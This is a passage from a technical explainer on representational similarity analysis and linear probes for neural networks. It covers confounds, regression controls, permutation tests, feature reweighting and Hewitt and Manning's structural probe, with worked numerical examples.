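The appearance matrix fit better only when networks were explicitly trained to classify lookalikes as animals. Duyck and colleagues also tried networks that favoured shape over texture, had recurrent connections or used language in visual processing, and none grouped lookalikes with animals.

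The scores of 0.57 and 0.70 should be interpreted carefully because the last layer of those retrained networks has only two units. Two lists of two numbers each always correlate at 1 or −1, so correlation distance puts every pair of images at either the minimum or the maximum distance. The layer's matrix therefore shows only which images the network put in the same class, and the RSA score is another measure of classification accuracy. A score of 0.57 corresponds to about 88% of images classified as intended, if errors are equally common in all three groups. The second-to-last layer has many more units and showed similar trends with smaller effects, which is better evidence that retraining changed the geometry.

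### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The networks in these studies are convolutional and date from 2012 to 2015. Vision transformers, which have since become common, divide an image into patches and can represent each patch using information from the others.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compares the two types of network on images made from puzzle pieces. The same pieces can form two different objects, so a pair of images can share either parts or a category without sharing the other. The study measures the average similarity for each kind of pair, which is effectively a small-scale RSA. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained to match images with captions, sensitivity to the arrangement of the pieces emerged in the intermediate layers and dominated the output. In every layer of ResNet50, images with the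 same parts were more similar than images with the same category. Sharing a category made a slight difference, and only in the last layer.

ResNet50 had a category score of 0.37 on Zeman and colleagues' Set B. This is compatible with the new result, because the images in Set B varied overall shape and did not hold the parts constant. A network may use local details to distinguish tools from animals of the same outline, and would then do badly when those details are the same. The new result therefore weakens the case that older networks represent category abstractly. It doesn't show that the transformer architecture itself is better at this, since EVA-CLIP also differs from ResNet50 in size, training data and training objective.

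For ordinary photographs, the choice of network seems to matter much less. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) compares the similarities between whole classes with those in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Two transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, had agreement scores of 0.85 and 0.82, while the best conventional network had about 0.84. CLIP, which learned from captions, showed more similarity between loosely related classes. Transformers may therefore look different from older networks only when the stimuli separate category from the visual features that usually accompany it.

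Unlike earlier vision networks, vision-language models receive text along with the image, so they can represent the same picture differently depending on the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) tested this in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 VL. The researchers drew 36 images, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes, and ran the model on them once with a question about the object's shape and once with a question about its colour. One 0/1 matrix recorded which images shared a shape, and another recorded which shared a colour.

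Shape scored higher than colour under both questions, but when the question was about colour, the score for shape fell and the score for colour rose. The balance between the two features in this model therefore depends on the prompt, so a single set of RSA scores describes that balance only for the prompt used.

The fall in the shape score doesn't prove that the shape signal became weaker. As in the two-feature layer, a stronger colour signal would lower the score even if the shape signal stayed the same. The design adds to this effect because no two of the 36 images share both shape and colour, so the shape and colour matrices correlate at −0.17.

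Song and colleagues also found, for each shape and colour, the direction in which objects with that attribute differ from the average object, and measured how far each object's representation extended along it. Representations extended further along the direction for the object's own shape when the prompt emphasised shape than when it emphasised colour. The reverse was true for colour. So the prompt changes the strength of each signal, not just the ratio between them. When they prevented this adjustment, the model became less confident in its answers.

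They also trained linear probes to predict a different property, whether an object was relevant to the question. Accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the accompanying text contained no question, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. These accuracies can't be compared directly with the RSA scores. A probe for colour would probably have succeeded under both questions, because the objects had only six plain colours, so it would not have shown the change in emphasis.

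### Three ways to arrange the same task

Hypothesis matrices can also describe how a network organises a task. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to respond to the same image differently depending on the context. Each of the 50 stimuli combined an image of a blurred spot, in one of 25 positions on a five-by-five grid, with a signal for task A or task B. The correct output was the spot's horizontal position *x* in task A and its vertical position *y* in task B, each on a scale from −2 to 2.

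A network could arrange these stimuli in at least three ways. Each can be written as a set of points, with 0 or 1 as the first coordinate to mark the task:

- The *grid* keeps both positions in both tasks. A stimulus is at (0, *x*, *y*) in task A and (1, *x*, *y*) in task B.
- The *orthogonal* geometry keeps only the relevant position and gives each task its own axis. A stimulus is at (0, *x*, 0) in task A and (1, 0, *y*) in task B.
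- The *parallel* geometry also keeps only the relevant position, but uses the same axis for both tasks. A stimulus is at (0, *x*, 0) in task A and (1, *y*, 0) in task B.

The hypothesis matrix for each geometry contains the Euclidean distances between its 50 points. A few pairs show how the predictions differ:

| Pair of stimuli, as (*x*, *y*) | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (−2, 2), both in task A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
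| (2, 2) and (2, −2), both in task A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) in task A and in task B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, −2) in task A and in task B | 1 | 3 | 4.1 |

The second pair differs only in the irrelevant position, which affects the distance only in the grid. The last two rows each compare one image across tasks. In the parallel geometry, but not the orthogonal one, the distance depends on whether the two tasks require the same answer.

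Over all 1,225 pairs, the orthogonal matrix still correlates at 0.83 with the parallel one and at 0.52 with the grid. A layer that matched the orthogonal matrix perfectly would therefore also score high on the parallel one. Flesch and colleagues avoided this problem by entering all three matrices into one regression, so that each matrix's coefficient reflects only what the others can't explain.

The best-fitting geometry depended on the size of the random weights at the start of training. With large starting weights, the network could solve the task mainly by adjusting its output weights, and its hidden layer changed little. After this *lazy* learning, the grid fitted best. With small starting weights, training reshaped the hidden layer. After this *rich* learning, the orthogonal geometry fitted best. Both fitted better than the parallel geometry.

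The grid in the lazy networks mostly comes from the input. Random weights roughly preserve the distances between images, so an untrained network would probably match the grid too. The orthogonal geometry is better evidence of learning, because the network had to shrink differences present in the images.

Flesch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a deeper convolutional network and pictures of trees. Leaf density mattered in one task and branch density in the other. After rich learning, the early layers resembled the grid, the intermediate layers resembled the orthogonal geometry, and the deep layers resembled the parallel geometry. After lazy learning, no layer adapted to the task. The parallel geometry may therefore have fitted the small networks poorly because they had only one hidden layer.

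### Why ordinary probes miss the difference

Both kinds of network learned the task, so the relevant position must be readable from both. Separate probes for the task, the horizontal position and the vertical position would reveal if a network had completely erased the irrelevant position, because one of them would fail. But networks often weaken irrelevant information without erasing it.

Suppose a layer shrinks the irrelevant position to a tenth of its size, so that a stimulus is at (0, *x*, 0.1*y*) in task A and (1, 0.1*x*, *y*) in task B. In both tasks, linear probes can tell left from right by the sign of the second coordinate and up from down by the sign of the third, and another probe can identify the task from the first. All three probes are right every time, as they would be for the grid. Yet this layer's distances correlate at 0.99 with the orthogonal matrix and at only about 0.6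 with the grid. Noise would make the weakened position harder to decode, but the probes' accuracy would then depend on the amount of noise as well as on the geometry.

Probes have even more trouble distinguishing the orthogonal geometry from the parallel one. In both geometries, the relevant position lies along a straight line within each task, so a probe trained and tested within one task decodes it perfectly. The geometries differ in the angle between the two tasks' lines. Distances between stimuli from different tasks depend on that angle, so a hypothesis matrix can detect it.

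A researcher can get the same information from probes by testing them across tasks. For example, a probe trained to read horizontal position in task A could be tested on vertical position in task B. It would succeed in the parallel geometry, where both positions lie along the same axis, but do no better than guessing in the orthogonal geometry. The accuracy of separate probes for each variable is not enough, because it doesn't show how the directions relate to each other.

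Flesch and colleagues ran this kind of test on brain scans of people doing the tree task. They trained a linear classifier on leaf or branch density in the task where it was relevant, then tested it on the same property in the other task. The classifier worked in early visual cortex, where a matrix based on branch density fitted best, but not reliably in three frontal and parietal regions, where the orthogonal matrix fitted best, so the classifier and the matrix comparison agree. However, some irrelevant information may have survived in one frontal region, where accuracy was above chance (p = 0.03) but did not meet the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

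Other networks also reach the right answers without the geometry a researcher might expect. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* describes a task in which the same sensory input occurs in different situations, and the situation determines what comes next. In mice that learned the task, neural activity for the different situations became nearly uncorrelated. Several recurrent networks, as well as transformers, predicted the next input accurately while their representations of the situations remained highly correlated. The paper explains that accurate prediction requires the situations to be separate only in the few directions the output depends on, so the other directions are free to vary. A probe could succeed by using those few directions.

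Flesch and colleagues' lazy networks learned up to ten times faster than their rich ones, but the rich networks were more robust to noisy inputs. The rich networks also kept their full accuracy when the hidden layer's activity was reduced to its three main directions of variation, while the lazy ones needed eight.

Up to about 60% of the hidden units in the rich networks were active in only one of the tasks. When the researchers switched these units off, accuracy fell to about 70%, which a network could achieve by applying one rule to both tasks. Switching off the units that were active in both tasks did not lower accuracy. In the lazy networks, it made little difference which of the two groups they switched off.

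## What else can create or hide a correlation?

Flesch and colleagues used a regression because their three matrices overlapped. Several other problems can raise or lower an RSA score without any change in how strongly the layer encodes the structure in question. Some of them also distort probe results.

### Features that go together in the stimuli

If the glossy objects in a set of photographs also tend to be round, a network that represents only glossiness will arrange the photographs in much the same way as a network that represents only shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a *mimic effect* in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, and they trained networks to show how strong it can be.

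In one study, researchers trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on photographs from ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then chose ten pixel positions, one for each category, whose distances from one another correlated at over 0.90 with those category distances. They altered one pixel in every image, at the position assigned to its category, and trained a second network on the altered images. This network relied entirely on the altered pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and close to chance without it.

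On images with the pixel, the two networks' RSA score was still about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for networks trained with pixel positions that didn't mirror the category distances, although these networks classified the altered images just as well.

The same manipulation worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues placed small patches in 3,200 images from eight categories so that the distances between patches mirrored activity in macaque visual cortex. A network that used only the patches matched the macaque recordings about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs (p = 0.38 for the difference). This comparison used only 28 category pairs, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality. But the supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational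 similarity analysis*, reports that the patch network scored even higher than the normal one when all 3,200 images were compared individually.

In the last experiment, the researchers took the positions from a hierarchy of six categories rather than from a recording. The pixels for animate things were close together, and the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks matched human visual cortex as well as networks trained on photographs did (p = 0.65), while networks trained with random positions scored significantly lower. Natural categories also form such hierarchies, and dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as in shape. Many features could therefore produce similar distances without anyone deliberately building those distances in.

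Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are probable. This goes beyond their evidence, because they planted every confound themselves and, as they acknowledge, their simulations can't show whether confounds drive the scores in existing studies. A defender of RSA could also reply that a representation is just a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same pattern do represent the images alike. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern depends on the images, since their networks matched on images with the pixel but stopped matching when it was removed.

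Part of this dispute is about what a model is for. The question is still disputed in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a response by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues to commentators in a wider debate. Mimicry does little harm if the only goal is to predict distances between brain responses, but it prevents researchers from learning which features the brain uses.

Dujmović and colleagues exempt matrices written from a theory, calling them a useful tool for comparing clearly defined hypotheses. This is only partly justified, because researchers know what a hypothesis matrix contains but not why the layer matches it. For example, a researcher could have written the hierarchy of six categories as a hypothesis matrix, and a network that saw only pixel positions would probably have matched it.

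Probes are more vulnerable to confounds than RSA in one respect, because a confound can raise a probe's accuracy just by marking the category, but it must also reproduce the distances to raise an RSA correlation. For example, the networks with random pixel positions classified the images perfectly, so a probe could have decoded the category from them, but their distances matched human cortex poorly. RSA loses this advantage when the hypothesis is a 0/1 matrix for two classes, because any feature that separates the classes then predicts the same distances.

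Confounds that bias probes can also bias RSA, because some researchers measure the dissimilarity of two categories by how rarely a classifier confuses them. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examines a dataset analysed this way and finds that a confound in the classifier's accuracy affects some categories more than others, so it also biases the RSA results.

### Changing the stimuli

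The surest remedy is to choose stimuli in which the two features vary independently, as Zeman and colleagues did with shape and category. If that is impractical, a researcher can edit the stimuli and check whether the score persists, as in the test that removed the pixel.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a method they call *counterfactual RSA*. It starts with two language models and a controlled edit *g*, such as a change to who did what in a sentence. The first model's matrix contains the usual distances between the original sentences. For the second model, each cell compares an original sentence with an edited one:

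$$d^{\,g}_{ij}=\text{dissimilarity between the representations of } x_i \text{ and } g(x_j)$$

The researchers correlate the two matrices over all cells with *i* ≠ *j* and subtract the result from the ordinary RSA score. A large drop means the agreement between the models depended on something the edit changed. Their edits to logical scope (which part of a sentence a word like *not* or *every* applies to) reduced the agreement substantially more than their edits to syntax, event roles or discourse structure.

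Wu and Khosla compare two models, but a hypothesis matrix could replace the first one. Suppose a layer matches a matrix of syntax trees. If syntax produced the match, replacing the words in each sentence while keeping its tree should leave the score roughly unchanged, and rearranging the same words into a different tree should lower it. The opposite pattern would suggest that shared words produced the match. However, agreement between the two models also fell for word lists and nonsense sentences, so a drop may partly reflect how odd the edited sentences are.

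### Overlapping hypotheses

If the stimuli can't change, the researcher can control for a rival hypothesis statistically, as Zeman and colleagues did with partial correlations. Let *d* be the layer's dissimilarities, *h* the hypothesis and *z* the rival. The partial correlation between *d* and *h* is then

$$r_{dh\cdot z}=\frac{r_{dh}-r_{dz}\,r_{hz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dz}^2)(1-r_{hz}^2)}}$$

A regression like the one Chrupała and colleagues used for spoken captions can make the same comparison. Their measure, the *partial coefficient of determination* or $R^2_{\text{partial}}$, equals the square of the partial correlation when the regression adds a single matrix. Swapping the layer's matrix and the hypothesis, as their analysis did, therefore doesn't change its value.

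The 2 by 2 design with the features *a* and *b* shows what regression can recover. Dividing its squared distances by 4 makes them exactly 9 times the matrix for *a* plus 1 times the matrix for *b*. The regression is

$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_a D^a_{ij}+\beta_b D^b_{ij}$$

and the six pairs give only three different equations:

| Pairs that differ in | Distance | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| *b* only | 1 | $\beta_0+\beta_b=1$ |
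| *a* only | 9 | $\beta_0+\beta_a=9$ |
| both | 10 | $\beta_0+\beta_a+\beta_b=10$ |

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives $\beta_b=1$, and subtracting the first from the third gives $\beta_a=9$, which leaves $\beta_0=0$. The regression finds the correct weights, although the plain correlation for *b* was −0.41.

This works only because squared distances add up across independent features. With plain Euclidean distances, the three values are 1, 3 and 3.16, and the weights are 2.16 for *a* and 0.16 for *b*. Their ratio is about 13 to 1, which matches neither the ratio of the strengths (3 to 1) nor that of their squares (9 to 1).

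The partial coefficient and the weights measure different things. The matrix for *a* alone leaves a squared error of 1, out of a total variation of 97.3. Adding *b* reduces the error to 0, so $R^2_{\text{partial}}$ for *b* is 1, the maximum, even though *b* accounts for about 1% of the variation. A partial coefficient can therefore reveal a weak feature that a plain RSA score hides, much as a probe would, but it can't show that the feature is weak. Researchers who want to know how the layer is organised should report the weights too.

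A control matrix can also describe the raw input. Two networks may look alike only because both preserve similarities already present in the images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts a similarity score for this effect in the first layer of image classifiers. After the adjustment, two networks with random weights scored 0.43, while a trained network and its fine-tuned copy scored 0.72. A matrix of pixel differences or shared words can serve as the control when researchers compare a network with a hypothesis.

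### What regression can't separate

If the matrices for *a* and *b* were identical, the data would determine only the sum of their weights, so 9 and 1 would fit as well as 5 and 5 or 0 and 10. When two matrices nearly coincide, the regression can estimate each weight, but imprecisely. A correlation of *r* between them multiplies the standard error of each weight by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, compared with uncorrelated matrices and the same leftover noise. At 0.48, the correlation between shape and category in Zeman and colleagues' Set A, the standard error is 14% larger. At 0.83 it is 79% larger, and at 0.99 it is seven times as large. Adding more pairs of the same kind reduces the error only slowly, so it is better to add stimuli for which the hypotheses make different predictions, such as Bracci and colleagues' cow-shaped mug.

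High scores don't show that the data can distinguish two hypotheses, since two nearly identical matrices can both score 0.9. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) points out that low scores don't necessarily mean poor discrimination between competing models.

Regression also fails when the control matrix measures the confound badly. Suppose a layer encodes only sentence length, and that the true differences in length correlate at 0.7 with a syntactic hypothesis. The researcher's measure of length is imperfect and correlates at 0.8 with the true one. If its errors are unrelated to syntax, it correlates at 0.56 with the hypothesis. The partial correlation for syntax is then

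$$\frac{0.7-0.8\times0.56}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.56^2)}}\approx 0.51$$

A layer that encodes no syntax still scores 0.51 after the attempted control. Regression also cannot remove a confound that nobody has thought of, which is Dujmović and colleagues' main worry about natural photographs.

Confounds also affect probes. If sentence length predicts a syntactic label, a probe can use length to predict the label, so the researcher has to balance lengths across labels or remove their effect. Balancing is often easier for a probe because it involves single stimuli, whereas RSA requires pairwise differences in length to be unrelated to pairwise differences in syntax.

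### A few oversized dimensions

Unwanted variation within the network itself can also hide a correlation. Suppose a two-valued feature, spread evenly over a layer of 768 units, accounts for 10% of the variance, and the rest is independent noise. With squared Euclidean distance, the feature's RSA score is about 0.9. Adding a single unit that varies at random and has as much variance as all the others combined lowers the score to 0.07, even though the original 768 units have not changed.

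Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that oversized dimensions with little causal influence on a language model's behaviour can distort measures of distance. Papadimitriou and Prince cite this finding as their reason for choosing Spearman distance, which replaces each activation with its rank within the vector and so limits the effect of very large activations.

For the larger models in their own study, switching to Euclidean or cosine distance hardly changed the scores for word meaning, so a few oversized dimensions evidently did not determine those results. But this check covered only the vocabulary embeddings. Later layers could still have the problem, so researchers should repeat the check there.

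Another remedy is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation, so that all units vary equally. In the example, this restores the score to about 0.9. But rescaling can also hide a feature. If the feature occupied one unit instead of being spread over all 768, and the oversized unit were removed, rescaling would lower the score from 0.91 to 0.03, because the feature's unit would then count no more than any noisy unit. Researchers should therefore report the score both with and without rescaling.

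*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a related problem in comparisons between networks. Geometry that is irrelevant to the task can completely dominate RSA, so two networks that compute the same function appear unrelated. Several procedures can remove this geometry before the comparison, and the corrected scores then increase with how well a regularised regression predicts one network from the other.

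A unit with unusually large activations affects a linear probe much less than it affects RSA, because the probe can give that unit a weight near zero. The exception is a probe whose training heavily penalises large weights.

### When equivalent networks have different distances

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) identifies a source of error that affects RSA but not probes. In its simplest example, four units with preferred directions 90 degrees apart encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The whole set of preferred directions can be rotated by any angle φ, and a linear readout can recover the encoded direction perfectly at every φ.

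Suppose the stimuli are the four compass directions. At φ = 0, each activates only its own unit, so all four representations are equally far apart. At φ = 45 degrees, each activates two units equally, and neighbouring directions share one of them. The squared distances are 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites.

A hypothesis matrix for a circle predicts smaller distances between neighbouring directions than between opposite ones. Its correlation with the layer is 1 at 45 degrees, but at 0 degrees it is undefined because the layer's distances are all equal. In a noisy layer at 0 degrees, the correlation would be close to zero. A researcher could conclude that one network represents the circle and the other does not, although both encode direction equally well.

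Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that ordinary training can move a network from one such arrangement to another, so its dissimilarity matrix drifts while it keeps doing the same task. They also find this effect in networks trained on images. A change in RSA score between two snapshots of a network therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned or lost anything. In the example, adding stimuli at directions between the compass points would make the circle visible again, and training several independent copies of the network would show how much the score depends on the arrangement. A new probe trained on each network would do equally well on all of them.

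### Which pairs produce the score?

A high score may come from a small or uninteresting group of pairs, so Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis of toy languages after removing pairs that share a label, such as two red circles.

Without those pairs, a completely collapsed network would have no variation left to correlate with the hypothesis. The hypothesis still varies because, in the language of colours and shapes, 16 of the 28 pairs of different labels share a colour or a shape and 12 share neither. A direct comparison of these two kinds of pair supported the same conclusion as the repeated analysis.

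This remedy needs a graded hypothesis, because a 0/1 matrix for the labels themselves contains only ones after the same-label pairs are removed, leaving no variation to correlate. The remedy would suit Chrupała and Alishahi's tree kernel with strict matching, where a few pairs with almost identical trees strongly influence the correlation.

Pairs that are far apart can also dominate the correlation. Wu and Khosla used RSA to compare 16 language models on sentences from the web. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs. It was about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5% in either model, and 0.31 with the nearest 20%. The models therefore match much better on broad differences between sentences than on fine ones. Part of the drop may be a statistical effect, since close pairs have a narrow range of distances, so the same amount of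 noise lowers the correlation more.

The same weighting would be useful for a hypothesis matrix. A layer could match a matrix of word meanings only because it separates animals from tools, without representing which animals are alike. A linear probe for a broad category would also miss this problem, but a probe trained to tell the animals apart would test for it directly.

### Could a random grouping score as high?

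A grouping can score high by chance, and how likely this is depends on the sizes of its classes. Suppose a layer places *the* far from *dog*, *cat*, *apple* and *pear*, which are all equally close to each other. A hypothesis that puts *the* in one class and the nouns in another scores 1. But a random grouping into classes of one and four words also puts *the* by itself one time in five. The other four possible groupings each score −0.25, so a perfect score is not surprising here even though the average is 0.

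The number of pairs makes the result look far stronger than it is. Five words make ten pairs, and the hypothesis picks out the four with a large distance. If the pairs were independent, the probability of doing this by chance would be 1 in 210. They are not independent, because one unusual word affects all four pairs that contain it. A standard significance test for correlations treats each pair as a separate observation, so it would have the same problem in any RSA study.

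A *permutation test* avoids it. The researcher shuffles the stimulus labels of the hypothesis matrix, moving each row together with the matching column, and computes the score again. This keeps the class sizes and the dependence between pairs, and breaks only the link between the hypothesis and the stimuli. After *M* shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1+M}$$

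With few stimuli, it is better to check every possible grouping. In the example with *the*, that gives p = 1/5. *Dog*, *cat*, *run* and *walk* can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so even the part-of-speech score of 0.97 has a p-value of 1/3.

Papadimitriou and Prince used a similar test when they compared their VerbNet hypothesis with a random-class matrix. If the random classes contain words from the whole vocabulary, the control differs from the real matrix in its words as well as its grouping, and verbs may be closer to one another than arbitrary words are. Shuffling the class labels among the same verbs would be a stricter control, and doing so many times would also show how much random scores vary.

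Chrupała and colleagues avoided dependence between pairs in another way when they analysed single moments of speech. They drew stimuli without replacement and used each in only one pair. The pairs are then independent as long as the stimuli are, but 2,000 stimuli give only 1,000 pairs instead of almost two million. This works for speech recordings, which contain a great many moments, but not for 18 colour terms, which would give only nine pairs.

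A significant permutation test shows that the layer and the hypothesis are related, but not why. A matrix comparing sentences by syntax tree can pass the test because it resembles a matrix comparing them by length. Adding the length matrix to the regression to control for length complicates the test, because shuffling the syntactic matrix also destroys its overlap with the length matrix. One solution is to shuffle sentences only within groups of equal length, which preserves that overlap.

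Testing a probe is simpler, because each held-out stimulus contributes one right or wrong answer. These answers can still depend on each other if the test set repeats the same word many times or contains several sentences built from one template. In that case, the researcher should keep related stimuli together in either the training or the test set, and count them as one group when estimating uncertainty.

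## Can the matrix comparison be fitted to data like a probe?

Plain RSA weights every unit of a layer equally, so a strong feature or a single unit with very large values can hide a weak feature. A probe avoids this problem by learning its weights. Several methods combine the two approaches. They use some of the stimuli to fit the layer's values to a target matrix, then compare distances or similarities with that matrix.

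### One weight per unit

The smallest adjustment is to learn one weight for each unit. The 2 by 2 design from earlier has the layer (3*a*, *b*) and four stimuli. The table shows its RSA scores for the two features when each unit's contribution to the squared distance is multiplied by a weight.

| Weights (first unit, second unit) | Distance if only *b* differs | If only *a* differs | If both differ | Score for *b* | Score for *a* |
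|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 36 | 40 | −0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1/9 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The second row equalises the two units. A researcher can do this without knowing the hypothesis, by dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation. The score for *b* then rises to only 0.5, because *a* still counts as much as *b*. The score reaches 1 only if the weights remove the first unit, and a researcher can find those weights only by fitting them to the hypothesis for *b*.

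Fitting to the hypothesis for *a* would instead remove the second unit, and *a* would also score 1. The two fitted scores are therefore equal, even though *a* accounts for 90% of the layer's variance.

Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, tested this approach on three image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Their target matrices came from brain scans and from people who arranged images by similarity, but the same procedure would work with a hypothesis matrix. The fitted similarity of stimuli *i* and *j* in a layer with *P* units is

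$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\beta_k\,z_{ik}\,z_{jk}$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the activation of unit *k* for stimulus *i*, standardized so that each stimulus's activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If every weight $\beta_k$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary correlation between the two representations.

The layers had between 4,096 and 802,816 units, while the largest image set had 118 images, or 6,903 pairs. With so many weights and so few pairs, an unrestricted fit could match almost anything. Kaniuth and Hebart therefore penalised large weights, fitted them on four fifths of the images and scored them on pairs from the remaining fifth. They held out whole images because pairs that share an image are not independent. If they trained on the pair dog–cat and tested on dog–car, information about the dog could leak into the test.

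Reweighting improved the match in 144 of 168 comparisons, 119 of them significantly, and made it significantly worse in eight. It also changed which network matched best. For early visual cortex and the 118 images, ResNet-50's average correlation over seven layers rose from −0.01 to 0.21. Before reweighting, it matched significantly better than both other networks only in the last of these layers, and afterwards in the last three. Storrs and colleagues also reweighted features in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study of nine vision networks. Kaniuth and Hebart report that the differences between the trained networks in that study became much smaller. Plain RSA rankings of networks may therefore depend on how strongly each network expresses features that they all contain.

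### When a feature has no unit of its own

One weight per unit works in the example because *a* and *b* each have their own unit. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, its units become $(3a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(3a-b)/\sqrt2$. All distances stay the same, but both units now vary mostly with *a*. No positive weights give *b* a score above zero. A negative weight on one unit can raise the score to 0.41, but only by treating stimuli as more alike the further apart they are on that unit.

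Kaniuth and Hebart allowed negative weights because they thought these could counteract features overrepresented in a layer. They required positive weights in part of their analysis and got similar results. A negative weight is harder to justify when the question is whether a layer places similar stimuli close together.

A linear probe has no trouble with the rotated layer, because subtracting the second unit from the first cancels *a* and leaves a multiple of *b*. A matrix comparison can do the same if it learns a full matrix *B* instead of separate weights. The squared distance between representations $\mathbf h_i$ and $\mathbf h_j$ becomes

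$$d_B(i,j)=\lVert B(\mathbf h_i-\mathbf h_j)\rVert^2$$

With the single row $B=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the score for *b* is 1. Any *B* with one row turns each representation into one number, as a linear probe does. With more rows, the fitted distances can represent structures that don't fit on a line, such as trees.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used such a matrix to look for dependency trees. Their hypothesis matrix for each sentence contains the path lengths $d_T(i,j)$ between its words. They trained *B* on annotated newspaper sentences to minimise

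$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|\,d_{T_\ell}(i,j)-\lVert B(\mathbf h^\ell_i-\mathbf h^\ell_j)\rVert^2\Bigr|$$

where $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence ℓ. Dividing by its square prevents long sentences, which have many pairs, from dominating the fit. The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

This is a matrix comparison with a trained distance measure. If *B* left the representations unchanged, the second term would be the layer's ordinary squared Euclidean distance. Unlike an RSA score, the loss penalises distances that are in the right proportions but the wrong size.

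Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and Coenen and colleagues later gave a geometric reason. Squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly if each link has its own axis. For *Jeff ate the apple*, *ate* can be at (0, 0, 0), *Jeff* at (1, 0, 0), *apple* at (0, 1, 0) and *the* at (0, 1, 1). The squared distance from *Jeff* to *the* is then 3, the length of the path between them in the tree. Plain distances can't do this for a verb with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 from the verb and 2 from each of the other dependents, which would put the verb halfway between every pair of them.

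To evaluate the fit on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance and counted the correct links. For each word, they also computed the Spearman correlation between fitted distances and path lengths, then averaged the results. This average is close to an RSA score with a fitted distance.

| Representation | Correct links (%) | Distance correlation |
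|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no network | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo word embeddings, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same embeddings after a random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| Base BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| Large BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The trained contextual layers clearly outperform every baseline, so they contain information about trees that can't be derived from word identities by fitting *B*. But the random recurrent layer already reaches 0.73, which makes a correlation of 0.86 much less impressive.

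A second matrix was trained to make the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth in the tree. It identified the root of the sentence 89.4% of the time in layer 15 of large BERT, compared with 64.4% for the random layer.

Accuracy stopped improving once *B* had 64 or 128 rows, although large BERT has 1,024 units per layer. Hewitt and Manning note that all three models they examined needed about the same number of rows. The number may depend on the trees rather than the model, since an exact copy of a tree with *n* words needs *n* − 1 axes. Either way, the tree distances need only a small part of the layer. If that part also accounts for little of the layer's variance, plain RSA would barely detect the distances.

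### Has the structural probe held up?

The probe's results depend on its training loss. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix *B* but trained it like a conventional parser. Their loss requires the correct tree to have the smallest total distance and ignores the distances between words with no direct link. On multilingual BERT, this version found more correct links than the original probe in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 percentage points in English, but the original probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine.

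Both versions have the same number of weights, so a difference in capacity can't explain the results. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer counting links, because researchers understand that measure better. When they replaced each version's distances with the path lengths in the tree it predicted, the average difference in correlation almost disappeared (0.0006). The parser's trees were therefore about as good as the other version's by this measure, although the parser hadn't spaced distant words correctly.

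In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also tested each layer's raw distances, without the probe's learned matrix *B*, which shows what training the probe adds. Overall, the fitted distances identified syntactic links far more accurately than the raw ones.

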